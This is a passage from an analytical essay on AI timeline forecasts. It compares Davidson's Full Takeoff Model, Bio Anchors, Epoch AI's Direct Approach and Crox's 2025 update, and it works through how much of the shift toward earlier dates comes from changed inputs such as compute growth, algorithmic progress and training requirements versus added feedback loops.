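- In Kwa's model, making research labour ten times as productive raises research output by only about 60% with mid-range inputs. In the FTM, automating half of all research tasks can raise output by a factor of two to eight.
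- Kwa's loop speeds up only software. Davidson's also speeds up hardware and the economy.
- Kwa's compute grows quickly whatever AI does, so the milestone is only about eight years away even without further feedback.

The last reason concerns inputs more than structure, and it would limit the saving even if Kwa gave AI a much larger role in research. The comparison with the FTM is also uneven because Kwa's milestone covers only AI research.

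*GATE* is harder to test this way, because a modeller who switches off the investment loop has to decide what replaces the planner's choices. Copying the planner's spending into a fixed schedule leaves the date unchanged. Using the much lower path of actual spending changes the date, but it also removes the planner's first-year jump in spending, which comes from foresight. A better test would keep the planner's spending for 2025 and then increase it at a preset rate. The date might not change much, since rapid expansion is expensive in GATE.

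## Changing the inputs and keeping the structure

Davidson ran the simulations of the Full Takeoff Model (FTM) a second time with the same equations and a much lower training requirement. Some readers thought his median requirement of about 10^36 FLOP was too high, so he tried a distribution with a median of about 10^31. The table gives the year by which AI can readily automate all cognitive tasks:

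| Percentile of simulations | Median requirement of 10^36 FLOP | Median requirement of 10^31 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2029.6 | 2027.0 |
| 20% | 2032.7 | 2028.6 |
| 50% | 2043.3 | 2033.7 |
| 80% | 2070.3 | 2044.1 |
| 90% | 2100 or later | 2054.9 |

Changing this one input moves the median by 9.6 years, or a little under two years per OOM. That is almost as large as the ten-year gap between Cotra's median and Davidson's. The 80th percentile moves by 26 years, but the early dates move by only a few years because they come from simulations in which the requirement was already low.

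### Three sets of inputs for the Direct Approach

Epoch AI's Direct Approach has no feedback loops, so different dates from it can only come from different inputs. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute ran it with numbers from a 2022 forecasting tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. They replaced three of Epoch AI's inputs and kept the rest, including the compute requirement:

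| | Epoch AI | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress (OOMs a year) | 0.21 to 0.65 | 0.09 to 0.20 | 0.15 to 0.23 |
| Cost of the largest training run | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
| Yearly growth in spending | 34% to 91% | 6% to 11% | 6% to 20% |
| Median date of transformative AI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Chance by 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |
| Chance by 2100 | 80% | 66% | 74% |

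Spending growth matters most, closely followed by algorithmic progress. The medians are up to 29 years apart, but the probabilities by 2100 differ much less, because even slow growth covers most of the plausible compute requirements by then.

The tournament closed in October 2022, before much of the research that Epoch AI used, so the forecasters had older data. They also disagreed with the model itself. With the superforecasters' inputs, the Direct Approach gives a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but their median answer was 3.75% when the organisers asked them directly. The experts' figures were 65% and 16%. The direct question defined transformative AI as a year in which world output rises at least 15% above its previous peak. Most of the superforecasters must therefore have doubted the compute requirement, or doubted that AI that met it would make the economy grow that fast. Better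 data on spending and algorithms wouldn't settle either doubt.

### Crox's update of the Full Takeoff Model

In 2025, John Crox updated the FTM with Epoch AI's newer estimates of growth and cut the training requirement by almost four OOMs, which gave a date of about 2030. The cut moved the date more than the faster growth did, though Astral Codex Ten presents the date as the result of putting Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model.

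These are the inputs he changed in the model:

| Input | Original value | Crox's value |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in the share of the world's chips used for the largest training run, before wake-up | 55% | 150% |
| The same, after wake-up | 110% | 150% |
| Yearly growth in the shares of labour, equipment and compute that go to hardware research, before wake-up | 1% | 14% |
| Yearly growth in the shares of labour and compute that go to software research | 18% for labour before wake-up | 140% for both, before and after wake-up |
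| Training requirement, with 2022 algorithms | 10^36 FLOP | 2 × 10^32 FLOP |

Crox kept Davidson's estimate that each doubling of research inputs gives 1.25 doublings of software efficiency. To match Epoch AI's finding that algorithms improve about threefold a year, he had to make the inputs grow 2.4-fold a year, since 2.4^1.25 is about 3. He also left the growth of world spending on chips unchanged, because the AI boom hadn't yet expanded chip production much. Raising that growth after wake-up from 19% to 40% a year would have brought takeoff forward by only about four months.

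He derived the new requirement from what AI could already do. He judged that the best systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and estimated that their training used about 10^27 FLOP in 2022 terms. In the FTM, going from 1% to 100% automation takes about 6 OOMs, so going from 2.5% to 100% takes a little over 5, which puts the new requirement at 2 × 10^32 FLOP.

The 2.5% is a guess, supported by tests of research engineering and interviews with researchers. The date isn't very sensitive to it. Starting from 1% instead gives a requirement of 5 × 10^32, which adds about four months at recent growth rates. The 6-OOM gap matters more. Because Crox measured the gap forward from a fixed present level of AI, each extra OOM raises the final requirement by one OOM and delays the date, the opposite of its effect in Davidson's version. Crox also used AI's performance on research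 tasks to set the requirement for the whole economy. Davidson expects research to be easier to automate than the rest of the economy, so Crox's requirement may be too low.

Running the model with each change separately gives these dates:

| What Crox changed | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2040 |
| Growth rates only | Late 2034 |
| Training requirement only | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

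Crox attributes about half of the total change to the growth rates. This is roughly right if the growth rates change first, since they then account for 5 of the 11 years. If the requirement changes first, faster growth accounts for only 3 or 4 years, because less growth is then needed to meet the requirement. Averaging the two orders attributes about 40% of the change to growth and about 60% to the requirement.

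With both changes, the model gives late 2028. The 2030 date is an average over scenarios with a wider range of assumptions. Full automation arrives in 2026 in the aggressive scenario, in 2027 or 2028 in the central one, and in 2035 in the conservative one. The aggressive scenario assumes that AI could already automate 10% of research tasks and narrows the gap to 4.5 OOMs. The conservative one starts at 1%, widens the gap to 8 OOMs, and cuts algorithmic progress to 1.5-fold a year. Crox calculated the scenarios in spreadsheets that leave out AI's early help with research, and added a speed-up by hand for roughly the last year before full automation. The 2030 figure is therefore only partly an output of the FTM.

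Crox's starting date is also 2040, although Davidson's best guess is 2044. This is probably because the interactive version includes the tradeoff between training and thinking time, which Davidson estimates is worth about five years. If so, about 4 of the 14 years between 2030 and 2044 don't come from the inputs that Crox changed.

### Observed and assumed growth

Crox and Astral Codex Ten give different figures for how fast effective compute grew and for how fast the older models assumed it would grow:

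| Yearly growth in effective compute | Astral Codex Ten | Crox |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | 10.7-fold | About 12-fold |
| Assumed in the older models | 3.6-fold | 2.5-fold |

Both observed figures include threefold growth in algorithmic efficiency. They differ because Astral Codex Ten puts growth in physical compute at 3.6-fold, while Crox puts it at 4- to 5-fold and uses the lower end. Over 9 OOMs, this difference changes the date by about five months.

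The assumed figures seem to describe different periods. Crox's 2.5-fold is the rate at which the interactive FTM starts, before wake-up. Most of it comes from physical compute, which nearly doubles each year, while software improves by about a quarter. The 3.6-fold figure is supposed to cover both Cotra and Davidson, but Cotra's inputs imply only about 2.3-fold growth after 2025. It presumably includes the years before 2025, when she expected spending on training to rise much faster. (It is a coincidence that 3.6 is also the observed growth of physical compute alone.)

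Crox says that progress has been five times faster than the model expected, because the observed growth factor of 12 is about five times the assumed 2.5. But arrival dates depend on orders of magnitude, and measured that way the observed rate is 2.7 times the assumed one on Crox's figures and 1.9 times on Astral Codex Ten's. Algorithms account for a little over half of the model's underestimate on Crox's figures and about three quarters on Astral Codex Ten's.

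### Whether algorithmic progress made Bio Anchors late

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argued in February 2026 that Bio Anchors gave such late dates mainly because Cotra assumed algorithmic progress of about 30% a year, when the observed rate was about 200%. Alexander doesn't think missing feedback was the problem. Davidson had added feedback, and his median of 2043 still looked too late. AI had also barely begun to speed up its own development, so leaving that out couldn't explain why progress had already been faster than forecast.

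The simplified Bio Anchors calculation supports him. Replacing only Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress with the observed one moves the medium-horizon date from about 2050 to about 2035. Also counting the progress made between 2020 and 2025 moves it to 2032. A threshold model with one corrected input therefore gives an earlier date than Davidson's feedback model did in 2023.

Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. The image-classifier study she started from implies about 0.23 orders of magnitude of progress a year, and she lowered this to about 0.11 out of caution. The observed rate is about 0.48. Her caution accounts for about a third of the error, and even the study's unadjusted rate would have been much too low. Alexander's explanation is that matching an old image classifier was an easy task with little room left for improvement,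 while algorithms for frontier AI still had a lot.

The observed rate is uncertain too. Crox notes that Epoch AI's estimate combines results from different tests and can't separate better algorithms from better training data.

#### Replies to Alexander

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had criticised Bio Anchors when it was new, replied that the model failed for a broader reason. He had expected researchers to find more productive ways to use compute, and thought that even fairly small advances of this kind would make Cotra's calculation obsolete. His examples include reinforcement learning on chains of reasoning and letting models think longer before they answer. Alexander had accepted that longer thinking arrived in 2024, but thought its effect was probably too small to explain much of the error.

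A critic on LessWrong sided with Yudkowsky and pointed out that GPT-5 used at most about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, while each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. If AI kept improving at the old pace with a much smaller increase in training compute, something else was contributing. Another commenter answered that letting models think longer soon costs more than hiring people, so it can replace only a few of the many orders of magnitude that training has provided. Whatever its size, a one-off gain from longer thinking isn't a feedback loop.

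Other readers doubted that correcting one number would have changed Cotra's conclusion. One suggested that if her estimate of algorithmic progress had been higher, she might have adjusted something else until the date looked reasonable again. Alexander answered that she had found only one suitable study and so had little freedom to choose. The same reader replied that Cotra's 2022 update brought her date forward through several other changes, which shows that the model had plenty of adjustable parts. No one can settle this by looking at the model, but the possibility of such adjustments is a good reason to write down inputs before calculating the date.

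*Open Thread 422*, also on Alexander's blog, relays an objection from David Schneider-Joseph about the requirement. Cotra estimated how far machine learning lagged behind the brain by comparing other machines with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons provide almost no information about the algorithms of 2020, and would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040. But the model uses the result as a requirement for 2020 algorithms and lowers it for every year of progress since.

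This objection matters more once the growth rate of algorithmic progress is corrected. Moving the base year by ten years changes the requirement by about 1 OOM at Cotra's rate, but by almost 5 at the observed rate. The correction makes Cotra's date look much better, but it also makes the date depend heavily on a base year that her evidence didn't determine.

Another reader's objection makes inputs harder to separate from structure. ChatGPT's success led investors to put far more money into AI, which a modeller in 2020 could hardly have predicted. Alexander replied that Cotra had predicted the size of 2025's largest training run almost exactly, so her spending forecast wasn't the problem. That is a good answer for spending on chips, but a different reader pointed out that money also pays for better algorithms, because successful AI draws researchers and research budgets into the field. If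 that is right, some of the threefold yearly improvement comes from the investment loop, and a modeller who enters it as a growth rate counts an effect of feedback as a correction to the inputs.

### Structure against inputs

The published dates fill three cells of a table that compares the two structures with old and new inputs. The fourth is a threshold model with new inputs, which nobody seems to have published:

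| | Old inputs | New inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold model | 2050 | About 2032 (simplified calculation) |
| Full Takeoff Model | 2044 | About 2030 |

The calculation behind the 2032 date keeps Davidson's central requirement of 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms:

1. OpenAI trained GPT-4, which it released in March 2023, with about 3 × 10^25 FLOP.
2. Three years of threefold algorithmic progress since 2020 made each FLOP worth 27, so the run was worth about 8 × 10^26 FLOP in 2020 terms.
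3. The requirement is 9.1 OOMs higher.
4. At 10.7-fold growth, or 1.03 OOMs a year, covering that distance takes 8.8 years and ends around the start of 2032.

Starting from GPT-3 avoids the adjustment for algorithms, because OpenAI trained it in 2020. Training it took about 10^23 FLOP, which leaves 13 OOMs and gives a date of early 2033. If a training run cost $60 million in 2023 and spending grows 2.5-fold a year, the run in 2032 costs a little under $200 billion, just within Cotra's spending limit.

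#### The order of the changes

Going from the top left of the table to the bottom right brings the date forward by 20 years. If a forecaster adds feedback first, the structure accounts for 6 of those years and the new inputs for 14. If the forecaster changes the inputs first, they account for 18 years and the structure for 2. So the same four dates can be used to attribute either 30% or 10% of the difference to structure, depending on the order of the changes.

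The credit each change gets depends on the order in which the changes are made, because feedback saves a share of the time progress would otherwise take, and faster growth leaves less time to save.

Averaging the two orders attributes 4 years (20%) of the difference to structure and 16 to inputs. Economists call this kind of average a Shapley value. It weights both orders equally, which is fair for dividing up a past disagreement, but for a practical question usually only one order is right. The 6-year figure is how much adding feedback would have changed Cotra's forecast in 2020, while the 2-year figure is more relevant to deciding whether to add feedback to a forecast made with recent data.

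#### Matching the inputs

The table's comparison isn't quite fair, because the 2030 date uses Crox's lower requirement and the 2032 date doesn't. His requirement of 2 × 10^32 FLOP is 5.3 OOMs above the late-2024 starting point of 10^27, so the threshold model would reach it around the start of 2030. With the same requirement, the FTM's date is late 2028, about a year earlier. Crox similarly estimates that feedback brings his central scenario forward by one to two years, and that AI would reach full automation by about 2030 without feedback.

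With the requirement kept at 10^36 in both models and only the growth rates changed, Crox's version of the FTM gives late 2034, nearly three years later than the threshold model. The later date comes from two other assumptions in the interactive FTM, not from feedback slowing AI down. The model measures the requirement in 2022 algorithms, which at threefold progress makes it almost 1 OOM more demanding. It also limits a single training run to 10% of the world's AI computing power, so training compute can't keep growing at the recent rate.

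A threshold model can include both limits. Crox says that with the original settings, physical compute grows by only about 25% a year after about 2029, once training runs reach the 10% cap. Using that rate from 2029 and the more demanding requirement moves the threshold date to 2036, more than a year after the FTM's. In every comparison with matched inputs, feedback therefore brings the date forward by one to two years when growth is fast, close to the 2 years in the table.

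The old-inputs column is less certain. If it used Crox's 2040 as the FTM's date instead of 2044, adding feedback first would appear to shorten the timeline by 10 years, and structure's average share would rise from 20% to 30%. But most of the extra 4 years probably comes from letting AI think for longer, which isn't feedback.

### Slower compute growth

The new inputs are based on recent growth, some of which can't last. Epoch AI estimates that the time developers spend on a frontier training run has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, because newer chips and algorithms would overtake them, and on current trends developers will reach that limit around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, compute per training run would grow about 2.6-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold, unless developers bought chips faster. The computing power of newly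 sold chips is already growing only about 2.5-fold a year.

The table shows whether the result holds under three slowdowns that begin in 2027. All dates come from simplified calculations that assume a requirement of 10^36 FLOP. The feedback dates also assume a gap of 4 OOMs in which AI speeds up only software, and they ignore diminishing returns. The last column gives structure's share of the total change from 2050, averaged over the two orders in which structure and inputs can be changed. The average uses 6 years for structure when it is changed first.

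| Growth from 2027 | Threshold date | Date with feedback | Years from feedback | Structure's average share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 2032.0 | 2030.3 | 1.7 | 20% |
| Training runs stop getting longer | 2032.8 | 2030.7 | 2.2 | 21% |
| Physical compute adds half as many OOMs a year | 2033.9 | 2031.2 | 2.7 | 23% |
| Software progress halves as well | 2037.1 | 2033.6 | 3.5 | 29% |

Slower growth makes structure more important because AI has more years to help. But even if both parts of effective compute grow at half their recent pace, the inputs account for about 70% of the change. Structure would matter as much as inputs on this measure only if growth fell most of the way back to what Cotra and Davidson assumed.
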